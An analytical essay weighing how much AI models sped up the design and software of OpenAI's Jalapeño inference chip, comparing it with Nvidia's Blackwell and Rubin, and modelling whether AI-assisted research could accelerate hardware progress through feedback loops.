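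The nine-month figure leaves out the early work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers counted from the first RTL code, though their timeline shows an architecture concept in late 2024. In their SemiAnalysis analysis *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025.

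The nine months also end long before OpenAI can use the chip. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) still gave that date in late October. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually in 2027, with most of the output late in the year. The table below dates the first RTL by counting back nine months from tape-out.

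| Milestone | Date | Months since first hiring | Months since first RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 0 | – |
| First RTL | About February 2025 | 7 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 | 9 |
| First deployment | End of 2026 (planned) | 29 | 22 |
| Most of the output | End of 2027 (planned) | 41 | 34 |

A custom chip ordinarily takes 1.5 to 2 years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Jalapeño's nine months is less than half the 21-month midpoint of that range. But if the usual figure includes architecture work, the better comparison is 16 months, which is only slightly quicker than usual.

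Even a large speedup before tape-out shortens the whole path by a smaller proportion. Suppose the stage from first RTL to tape-out would have taken 18 months without AI, instead of 9. First deployment would then have come 38 months after the first hiring instead of 29, so doubling the speed of that stage would have made the whole path 1.3 times as fast.

OpenAI has been slower than Nvidia after tape-out. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of Nvidia's Rubin to October 2025, and Rubin systems began shipping ten months later, in August 2026. Jalapeño will need about 13 months if OpenAI keeps to its plan. Nvidia has much more experience bringing chips into production, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that AI shortened the work in the factory.

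OpenAI has also revised the chip. The first version, A0, ran in its laboratory in 2026, and a second, B0, was in the factory by August. According to Shan and colleagues, B0 does about 25% more work per watt. If B0 is the version that goes into production, Jalapeño will be one of many chips that needed more than one attempt, although A0 did run real models.

### What AI did in the design

OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on Jalapeño in early 2025, according to an account it published in November 2026. The model suggested changes to the arithmetic circuits, such as sharing hardware between operations and storing fewer intermediate results. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

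The team estimates that these changes reduced the area of the standard cells by 10% in the matrix unit and about 13% in the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once. In August, OpenAI had put the vector unit's saving at only 8%, as Shan and colleagues reported. The two figures may measure different things, such as the area of the logic cells alone and that of the whole unit. The redesigned circuits work in the finished chips, but the size of the savings depends on the quality of the human designs OpenAI compared them with.

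OpenAI also claimed at the Hot Chips conference that AI had improved a multiplier for 16-bit numbers by 56% over a human baseline. ServeTheHome lists this among gains in power, performance and area, without specifying which one the figure measures. The result is for one small circuit. If we assume that matrix units took up 30% of the die and vector units 10%, savings of 10% and 13% would free about 4% of the die. OpenAI says it used the space it saved to fit more computing power into the chip.

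These gains improved the chip, but they don't show that it was finished sooner. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring possible circuits and shortening each round of design, measurement and verification. The engineers could still make major changes on the day they froze the RTL. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the models' effect on the timeline "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many weeks or engineer-months the models saved, a figure that would be much more useful than the total project time.

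OpenAI has since worked with AMD on chips that AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on parts of AMD's flagship GPU, and single-digit percentage gains on key blocks of the company's next flagship CPU. The model rewrote the RTL and used Synopsys tools to check that each block behaved the same. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing.

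OpenAI describes the GPU work as roughly a year of progress in under five months, which would make it at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. But this is the time needed to reach a given improvement in the circuits, and AMD won't necessarily release the GPU seven months earlier. A company might instead use the gain to release a better chip on the same date.

AI models have improved since OpenAI designed Jalapeño. OpenAI tested several generations on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, asking each model to increase how many instructions the processors ran per second. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was generous, since a design could use up to 16 times the original area, and OpenAI estimated clock speeds from logic synthesis rather than a complete layout. All the models scored higher when they designed a processor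 from written requirements than when they improved the existing one, perhaps because they could leave out features the test didn't reward. Still, the results suggest that Jalapeño's schedule may understate how much today's models could contribute.

### AI-written software after tape-out

AI may have saved more time in writing the chip's software than in designing its circuits. A new chip is of little use until someone writes kernels for it, and OpenAI started with none for Jalapeño. OpenAI designed the chip to be easy for AI to program, with explicit control over where data is stored and when the cores communicate.

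OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to get three open models that weren't in its original plan running at high speed within two months. Two of them, including DeepSeek R1, come from other companies. DeepSeek R1 processes its record of the conversation in an unusual way, and OpenAI had no kernel for this. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote one without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. They also report that throughput more than doubled in some settings in less than two weeks.

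For selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the company's existing kernels, which experts had written. By Amdahl's formula, if these parts took up half of the model's running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The experts could perhaps have improved their kernels with more time.

The agents can test kernels before the chip arrives because OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured speed to within 5%. OpenAI still has to wait for the chip to come back from the factory before deploying it, which limits how much time faster programming can save on the whole project.

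### Other reasons for the speed

OpenAI attributes the nine-month schedule to close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, its AI models and Broadcom's expertise. Broadcom could have saved a lot of time without any AI. Tom's Hardware notes that the company reuses much of its logic across the chips it develops for different customers. This reuse leaves fewer blocks to design and verify.

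The team was also very experienced, and a team that has built similar chips before makes fewer mistakes. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, helped build several generations of Google's TPUs and co-founded a company that made chip verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. Jalapeño's matrix unit belongs to the same broad family of designs as the TPU's, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

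OpenAI avoided some risks as well. Ho said in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the team had made "very pragmatic decisions" to finish quickly. For example, it chose an established AMD processor over a newer Nvidia one to control the system, partly because OpenAI's partners knew the AMD chip. As a newcomer, OpenAI also had no older chips or customer software to stay compatible with.

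The engineers wrote parts of the design in XLS, a language that describes circuits at a higher level than RTL. Software generates the RTL from that description, so a late change can require much less rewriting. Using XLS could explain some of the flexibility that OpenAI credits to AI, although XLS and AI probably work well together.

Money and a capable partner don't guarantee a fast project. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI, but their programs haven't progressed as far. This comparison makes OpenAI's result more impressive, but it doesn't show how much of that result is due to the models rather than the team that used them.

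Without AI, the same team, with Broadcom's blocks and the same cautious choices, might have needed 12 to 15 months from first RTL to tape-out. In that case, the models would have saved three to six months and made the path from first hiring to deployment 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. These figures are guesses, but they show that a nine-month tape-out is compatible with a fairly small contribution from AI.

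### Jalapeño against Blackwell and Rubin

Jalapeño's fast development is less impressive if the chip performs badly. OpenAI tested it on InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark for running language models, and reported that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. The table gives the highest throughput on each model. The last column multiplies throughput per kilowatt by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

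| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Jalapeño's advantage per watt | Jalapeño's throughput per chip, relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5× | 0.8× |

Jalapeño does about as much work per chip as the Nvidia GPUs, or slightly less, but uses much less power. Shan and colleagues consider work per watt the right measure for OpenAI because the company is short of electricity for its data centers rather than money or space. Jalapeño's measured power stayed at or below 550 watts in these tests, so using its official rating doesn't overstate its efficiency.

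OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers up to 104 times the throughput of the GB300 when both respond at the GB300's fastest speed. At that speed, the GB300 handles very few users at once. The figure is relevant for customers who need extremely fast answers, but much less relevant to ordinary use.

The main comparison leaves out multi-token prediction, which gives Nvidia an advantage. In this method, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the GB300 used it on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño didn't, Jalapeño's lead per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. OpenAI expects its own chip to gain considerably once the method is in place.

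SemiAnalysis checked only part of this. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored as well on a set of mathematics problems when running on Jalapeño as they do on Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis didn't run the full set of benchmarks. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis prefers its newer AgentX benchmark, which uses long, multi-turn conversations and puts more strain on the software, but it hadn't seen any AgentX results for Jalapeño.

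They also call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Jalapeño will compete with Rubin. Both use HBM4 memory and the same generation of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The specifications below show how much the choice of comparison matters. Jalapeño's figures come from Shan and colleagues and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and the values per watt are peak speed divided by rated power.

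| | Jalapeño (B0) | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| 4-bit speed, dense (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 13.4 | 15 | 35 |
| 8-bit speed, dense (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 3.4 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 15.4 | 8 | 22 |
| 4-bit operations per second per watt (10¹²) | 19 | 11 | 15–19 |
| 8-bit operations per second per watt (10¹²) | 4.9 | 3.6 | 7.6–9.7 |
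| Bandwidth per watt (gigabytes per second) | 22 | 5.7 | 10–12 |

In 4-bit arithmetic, Jalapeño's peak speed per watt is 1.8 times the GB300's but no better than Rubin's at its most efficient setting. OpenAI ran its tests on A0, an older version of Jalapeño. If the full 25% difference between the versions applies to peak speed per watt, A0's was 1.4 times the GB300's and 1.8 times the GB200's. The measured ratios were 1.5 to 1.7 against the GB300 and 1.9 against the GB200, so peak speed per watt alone predicts most of Jalapeño's advantage at high throughput.

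The newer process and the focus on inference can explain much of that peak. Jalapeño is four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, while Rubin is only twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit. OpenAI could favor 4-bit arithmetic because it buys other chips for training, which often needs more precise numbers. The high memory bandwidth comes from HBM4 and from pairing a lot of it with relatively little computing power. AI-assisted circuit design contributed to the arithmetic speed, but savings of around 10% in two kinds of unit can't account for a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times.

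Jalapeño may still beat Rubin in practice. Shan and colleagues found that it produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction. The two were about equal in tokens per dollar. But Rubin's results came from early samples, and software for both chips was still improving quickly. The comparison is good evidence that a first chip can be competitive, which is unusual, but it isn't good evidence that AI made Jalapeño competitive.

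### First-silicon success and late projects

Industry surveys show more delays and more repeated tape-outs, though they might show fewer if AI were already shortening most chip projects. In the Wilson Research Group study, which Siemens conducts every two years, the share of projects whose first silicon was good enough for production fell from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024 (Flaherty, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*). Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5%.

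Harry Foster of Siemens told Semiconductor Engineering that about two-thirds of chip projects used to run late, and that the share rose to 75% in 2024 (*First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). Most projects were still behind schedule in 2026, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

The longer trend is uncertain because in 2024 Siemens switched from recruiting participants through industry mailing lists to using a company that supplies survey participants and screens them for experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. The drop from 14% to 5% isn't affected, since both surveys used the new method. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on the relevant kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. For a random sample of 320, the margin of error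 would be roughly 2.4 percentage points.

In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they already used AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. The survey's definition of AI includes older optimisation methods, so the 82.8% figure doesn't mean that most teams use language-model agents.

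These results don't show that AI makes chips less reliable. Designs have become more complex, with more processors, software and security requirements. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) also notes that processors and AI accelerators make up a growing share of the projects, which could lower the success rate even if no type of project did worse. Without AI, the results might have been worse. Companies may also use any time they save to attempt more ambitious chips.

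The survey does show room for improvement, since verification takes up roughly half of project time. If nothing else overlapped with verification, then by Amdahl's formula, doubling its speed would make a project 1.33 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast would make the project 1.82 times as fast. Fewer repeated tape-outs would save more time. Companies new to designing their own chips could benefit most, because their first-silicon success declined especially sharply in 2024, as Foster reports in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

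### Yearly releases

Companies now launch AI chips more often than they did a few years ago, which might suggest that design has become faster. The table lists the main data-center chips by launch year.

| Company | Chips and launch years |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | P100 (2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020), H100 (2022), Blackwell (2024), Blackwell Ultra (2025), Rubin (2026) |
| AMD | MI100 (2020), MI250X (2021), MI300X (2023), MI325X (2024), MI350 series (2025), MI455X (2026) |
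| Google | TPU v2 (2017), v3 (2018), v4 (2021), v5e and v5p (2023), Trillium (2024), Ironwood (2025) |

Nvidia showed investors a plan for yearly releases in October 2023, and Jensen Huang confirmed it in May 2024. AMD announced a yearly schedule the following month. Both companies made the decision before OpenAI began using o3-mini on Jalapeño. Machine-learning tools for circuit layout already existed, but the surge in demand for AI chips after ChatGPT's release was a simpler reason to hurry.

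Some yearly releases are modest updates. AMD's MI325X is largely an MI300X with more and faster memory, and Blackwell Ultra is an improved Blackwell. Nvidia still releases a new architecture about every two years, as it has since 2020. The gap between Google's TPU generations shrank from two or three years to one, but Google was already using AlphaChip during the longer gap between the v4 and the v5e.

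More importantly, the time between releases doesn't show how long each chip takes to develop. If every project takes 30 months, a company can still release a chip each year by starting a new project every 12 months and running two or three at once. This requires more engineers, but not a faster design process. Detecting an effect of AI would require the start date of each project, which chip companies rarely publish.

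### What a controlled comparison would need

The cleanest test would give two groups of teams the same specification, manufacturing process, licensed blocks and budget, and let only one group use AI. It would measure the time from the same starting point to qualification for production, not tape-out, because a team can reach tape-out early by leaving bugs for later. It would also compare power, performance, area and the number of tape-outs, because a team could finish sooner by designing a worse chip.

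One pair of projects wouldn't be enough. Suppose durations vary between teams with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, and AI makes projects 20% shorter. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of projects needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 × (0.25 / 0.20)² = 25.

Fifty advanced chips at $400 million each would cost $20 billion. Researchers could run the experiment for much less with small chips on an old manufacturing process, but the result might not apply to a chip designed by hundreds of engineers.

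A company could more realistically run a trial within one project. It could randomly assign similar blocks to engineers with and without AI, then compare the hours worked, the bugs found later and the quality of the layouts. This would fairly measure AI's effect on each task. To estimate its effect on the schedule, the company would also have to record which task held up the project at each stage.

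OpenAI's second chip, which was deep in development in August 2026, will provide some more evidence. The team and many of its methods will be the same, while the AI models will be better. But the engineers will also have more experience and be able to reuse existing software and circuits, so a shorter schedule alone wouldn't show how much of the time saved came from AI.

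## Whether AI-assisted design can raise the rate of hardware progress

AI can improve chips without speeding up hardware progress. Suppose AI tools bring every AI chip to market nine months early. Price-performance grows by 49% a year in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, so buyers at any date would get 1.49^0.75, or 1.35 times, as much performance per dollar as they otherwise would. But next year's chips would also come nine months early, so annual growth would stay at 49%. If AI instead raised every chip's performance per dollar by 10%, the gain would equal about three months of progress at the current rate (ln 1.1 / ln 1.49 = 0.24 years).

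Price-performance grows faster only if new generations come more often with the same gain, or if each generation brings a larger gain. The assumed baseline in the table is that a new generation normally comes every two years and offers 2.2 times the price-performance of the last one.

| Effect of AI | Growth per year | Lead over the old trend after 2 years | Lead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
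| None | 49% | – | – |
| Every chip is 10% better | 49% | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Every chip arrives nine months early | 49% | 1.35× | 1.35× |
| Each generation gains 10% more than before | 56% | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| Generations come every 15 months instead of 24 | 89% | 1.6× | 11× |

Two of these rows involve a saving of nine months. A company that shortens development from 30 months to 21 gets a one-off gain of 1.35 times. To get the 11-fold lead, it would have to shorten every gap between generations by nine months, with each generation still bringing the full 2.2-fold gain. A single chip such as Jalapeño isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, however quickly it reached tape-out.

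Circuit optimisation has a similar problem, because a program that shrinks a multiplier by 15% probably can't do it again on the same multiplier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's result comes from one run on a software problem, so it is only suggestive for chips. Better models may also find improvements that earlier ones missed, as OpenAI's recent work on AMD's already optimised circuits suggests, but this would have to happen repeatedly to produce a lasting rise in growth.

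### The research effort behind Moore's Law

Economists who study this question usually treat technology as the product of research. In a standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate of a technology depends on two things:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β,

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes with more effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances.

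For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of the technology. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to a study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured the research effort behind Moore's Law. It divided semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. The study assumed that chip density doubled every two years throughout, so each unit of effort contributed one-eighteenth as much to growth in 2014 as in 1971.

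Their figures also give an estimate of r. In 43 years, density doubled 21.5 times. Effort doubled log₂ 18, or about 4.2, times. So

r ≈ 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.

An 18-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with such a high return. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.2, which gives an r of 5. Each doubling of density then takes about 15% more effort than the last (a factor of 2^0.2), and over 21 doublings these increases compound to a factor of about 18.

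*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computer hardware among the fields where a steady rate of progress has required substantially more research labour. Progress would therefore slow if the supply of researchers stopped growing, but it could still speed up if the supply grew fast enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the more general point that improvements can come faster in calendar time even as each one takes more work.

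### What more research effort would do

AI could act as an increase in research effort, by making engineers more productive or by doing some of their work. Suppose effort suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at its old pace. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the model gives the following path for a technology that used to double every two years:

| Years after effort doubles | Doubling time | Lead over the old trend |
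|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 year | – |
| 5 | 1.3 years | 3.6× |
| 10 | 1.5 years | 7.6× |
| 20 | 1.75 years | 16× |
| Eventually | 2.0 years | 32× |

This too is a one-off gain, but growth takes decades to return to its old rate, and the technology ends up five doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For a forecast of the next ten years, a large one-off increase in research effort can therefore matter as much as a permanent change in the growth rate.

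Hardware progress stays faster only if research effort keeps growing faster. If AI tools made researchers a few percent more productive every year, raising the growth of effort from its historical rate of about 7% a year to 10.5%, an r of 5 implies that the doubling time would eventually fall from 2 years to about 1.4. Tools that improve steadily would therefore speed up progress more in the long run than a single tool that never gets better.

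The historical data don't determine λ, which governs how quickly progress responds to added effort. An r of 5 fits a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 equally well. With those values, doubling effort would at first raise the growth rate by only 41%, rather than 100%, and the technology would take even longer to reach its 32-fold lead.

### How far to trust an r of 5

The estimate of r depends on whether progress means more transistors per chip or greater transistor density. The number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years, partly because chips got larger. From the Intel 4004 to Nvidia's P100, density alone doubled about every 2.6 years. At that rate, it doubled around 16 times between 1971 and 2014, which lowers r to about 4.

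Progress has also slowed on some measures since then. The table shows the value of r that each trend implies if research effort still doubles every ten years, as it roughly did until 2014, and if it now doubles every five years.

| Measure | Doubling time | r if effort doubles every 10 years | r if effort doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations per dollar, AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 years | 5.9 | 2.9 |
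| Transistors per chip, since 1971 | 2.0 years | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Energy efficiency, since 2000 | 2.7 years | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Density, H100 to Rubin | 3.7 years | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Logic density, TSMC's N3E to A14 | about 9 years | 1.1 | 0.6 |

These calculations are rough, because both growth rates for effort are assumptions and each measure reflects different research. They also assume steady growth. If progress is slowing while effort keeps rising, the true r is lower than this method gives. An r of 5 describes the whole era of Moore's Law, but the returns to research on smaller transistors may now be much closer to 1.

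Bloom and his co-authors may also have underestimated how fast research effort grew. Research money pays for test wafers, instruments and computers as well as people. Dividing all of it by wages assumes that computing prices rose as fast as wages, when they actually fell sharply. Cunningham and colleagues raise this problem for AI research, where computing prices fall rapidly and wages don't. Suppose a tenth of the chip industry's research budget went to computing, and computing became 35% cheaper each year relative to wages. True effort would then have grown about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than measured, and r would be about 3.4 instead of 5.

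Some of the improvement may not have come from research. Manufacturers learn by producing millions of wafers, and chip companies benefit from advances in optics and chemistry that others pay for. If such sources supplied half of the doublings, r would be half as large. These corrections all lower r, but it would take several together to bring its historical value below 1.

### Three feedback loops

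The value of r matters because better hardware could increase research effort. If AI systems did the research, better chips would run more of them, or smarter ones, which would design still better chips.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide the improvement of AI into three such feedback loops. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They stress that their estimates of the odds are very rough.

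| Loop | What AI would do | Main delays | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and other software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Do all the mental work of improving chips at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Bringing new technology into factories (months), making enough new chips (many months) | About 65% |
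| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots | Building new factories (years) | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first because AI labs can train on data from their own work and test software quickly. In chip research, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to new ones and never reaches an AI lab, and many experiments need real silicon. They expect chip production to come last because it also requires capable robots.

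A feedback loop doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. Better chips already run better chip design tools, but hardware progress hasn't sped up. Acceleration depends on whether each doubling of research input produces more than one doubling of output. To see why, suppose AI systems do all the research, their number rises in proportion to computing per dollar, and new chips are available immediately. The first doubling in the table takes two years.

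| r | λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

If r is 5, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but λ determines whether the change is dramatic or gradual. If r is below 1, automation could give a large initial boost, but progress would then slow down.

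*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note by the same three researchers, estimates r for chip technology. They start from a historical value of about 5 for computing per dollar and assume that mental work makes up 60% of research inputs, which gives 3. They double this to 6 because better hardware lets developers train a more capable model as well as run more copies. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and allow for a further reduction because many experts think current technology is near its limits. For software, they put r at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

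Hardware research may offer higher returns than software research, but with longer delays. This is a reasonable argument for taking the chip loop seriously even if software improvements run out. But the steps from 5 to 4 include an assumed share, a doubling and a discount, and different choices would give a very different answer. Without the doubling for more capable models, the result would be about 2, before the allowance for limits.

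### How long the chip loop takes

The delay in the chip loop depends on which part of chip technology improves. Davidson and colleagues note that a foundry can start making a new chip design within weeks. An improvement to a lithography machine takes longer, because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, has to build the new machine and a foundry then has to install it. Advances in basic materials can take longer still.

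A new chip design has little effect until many chips have been made from it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling every 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which would shorten this delay. Developers could shorten it further by reserving the first chips for their own research.

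The delays make the fastest row of the table above unrealistic. Its fourth doubling takes less than five months, but Nvidia needed about ten months just to get from Rubin's tape-out to the first shipments. Delays limit how often the benefits of one generation can feed into the next, and the effect is greater when they are long relative to the doubling time. They don't lower r, so they don't determine whether progress eventually accelerates.

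Davidson and colleagues think chips could improve about 100-fold, or less than seven doublings, before reaching the physical limits of the current paradigm. An accelerating loop would use up those doublings quickly, and further progress would then depend on new kinds of hardware.

### Experiments that take months

Chip research requires physical experiments. Engineers must test a new manufacturing process on wafers, and a wafer takes three to four months to go through the full process. If each experiment requires the result of the previous one, they can complete only three or four rounds a year, no matter how many AI systems analyse the data. They can often test a few steps faster on partly finished wafers, but interactions between steps show up only in the complete process.

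This is an example of a limit that Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, describes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that standard growth models let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. He considers this implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

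More researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into useful parts. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible parallelization technology. An accurate simulator of a production line is one example, since it would let engineers test many changes at the same time. He distinguishes three outcomes after AI automates research:

| How parallelization technology improves | Effect on progress |
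|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Accelerates as in the standard models |
| Faster than the technology itself, but more slowly than research input | Accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth | May grow faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody has measured which case applies to chips. Chip design is probably easier to split into parallel work than process research, because engineers can simulate thousands of circuits at once. The historical r isn't enough to tell, because effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, which gave the industry time to develop better ways of coordinating it. An 18-fold increase within a year or two could produce far more duplicated work.

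Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to very rapid progress. AI researchers could share results more easily than people, become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and build better simulators. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect longer and less certain timelines. It applies especially to hardware, where a failed experiment can waste months.

### Equipment and other scarce inputs

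In the historical record, companies increased all their research inputs together, so the gain will be smaller if AI multiplies only the thinking. A simple way to account for this is to multiply r by the share of research spending that goes to thinking. With an r of 5 and a share of 60%, the effective r is 3, as in the companion note.

The break-even share is then 1/5, or 20%. If mental work accounted for less than that share of research inputs, the chip loop wouldn't accelerate by this measure even if AI did all of the mental work. The growth in density from the H100 to Rubin implies an r of 2.7, which would raise the break-even share to 37%. The extra benefit that Davidson and colleagues expect from more capable models would lower both thresholds.

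But the share could change. This method assumes that extra thinking can partly replace equipment, for instance when a better simulation saves a test wafer. Ten times as much thinking with the same equipment would be worth about four times as much research effort (10^0.6). If engineers instead need a fixed amount of equipment for each idea, ten times as much thinking would achieve almost nothing once the test line was full. As thinking became cheap, equipment would take up most of the cost of research, and the effective r would fall.

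In reply, Davidson and colleagues argue that the fastest parts of the loop would come first, and that the resulting AI progress would shorten the slower ones. They also think that chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress than basic materials science does. AI could plan better experiments, get more information from each wafer and help engineers build machines sooner. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI is already useful for physical research, and so far there is much better evidence that it is useful for designing circuits.

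### Faster design with the same factories

Design supplies only part of the gain in each generation. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, design accounted for half of the 49% annual growth in price-performance. If AI doubled the pace of design progress and manufacturing kept improving at the same rate, growth would rise to 1.49^1.5 − 1, or 82% a year. That rate couldn't last if designers ran out of improvements to make with the same transistors.

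Design's share would be much higher by Dally's accounting, in which manufacturing contributed only 13% of Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain in a decade. But most of the rest came from number formats and matrix instructions, which have little room left for improvement. AI could deliver the remaining gains sooner without increasing their total.

Cunningham and colleagues model the same problem for algorithms. In their example, AI improves only one of two processes that a system needs. The other process soon limits the whole system, as in Amdahl's formula, so progress speeds up only temporarily. A chip whose arithmetic improves while its memory stays the same would reach a similar limit.

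This limit also applies to more frequent releases. TSMC plans a new node for AI chips every two years. If Nvidia released a new generation every 15 months, some generations would have to use the same node as their predecessors, so they would improve less. The 89% growth in the first table does not account for this, so it is better read as an upper bound on growth from faster design alone.

### AI in chip manufacturing

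AI could raise the rate of hardware progress more if it also sped up manufacturing research. Computational lithography is the most developed example of software that could help. A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer, but the features are so small that the light blurs and distorts them. Engineers alter the shapes on the mask to compensate. Calculating these corrections for one mask can take a large computer cluster days or weeks.

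In 2023 Nvidia introduced cuLitho, a program that uses GPUs to run the calculations needed to design photomasks. Nvidia claimed that it was about 40 times faster and could process overnight a mask that used to take two weeks. In 2024 Nvidia and TSMC announced that TSMC was putting the software into production, and Nvidia said that generative AI had since doubled its speed.

Most of this gain comes from running an established physics calculation on faster chips, and AI contributes only the last factor of two. It is still a working example of the hardware loop, because GPUs now help make the masks for later GPUs. The effect on the schedule is small. Bringing a chip forward by 13 days gives a one-time gain of about 1.4% at the current rate of progress, and the wafers still spend months in the factory.

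Faster mask calculations may help more in process research, where engineers try many masks before a node is ready. They also make more complicated mask shapes practical, which can print finer or more reliable patterns. Intel's use of machine learning to improve yield could lower the cost of each working chip. But yield can't exceed 100%, so a factory where 80% of chips already work can increase its output of working chips by at most a quarter. To raise the long-run growth rate, AI would have to shorten the development of new nodes or make each node a bigger improvement. Mask calculation speed and yield don't measure either of these.

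### Hardware in economic models of AI

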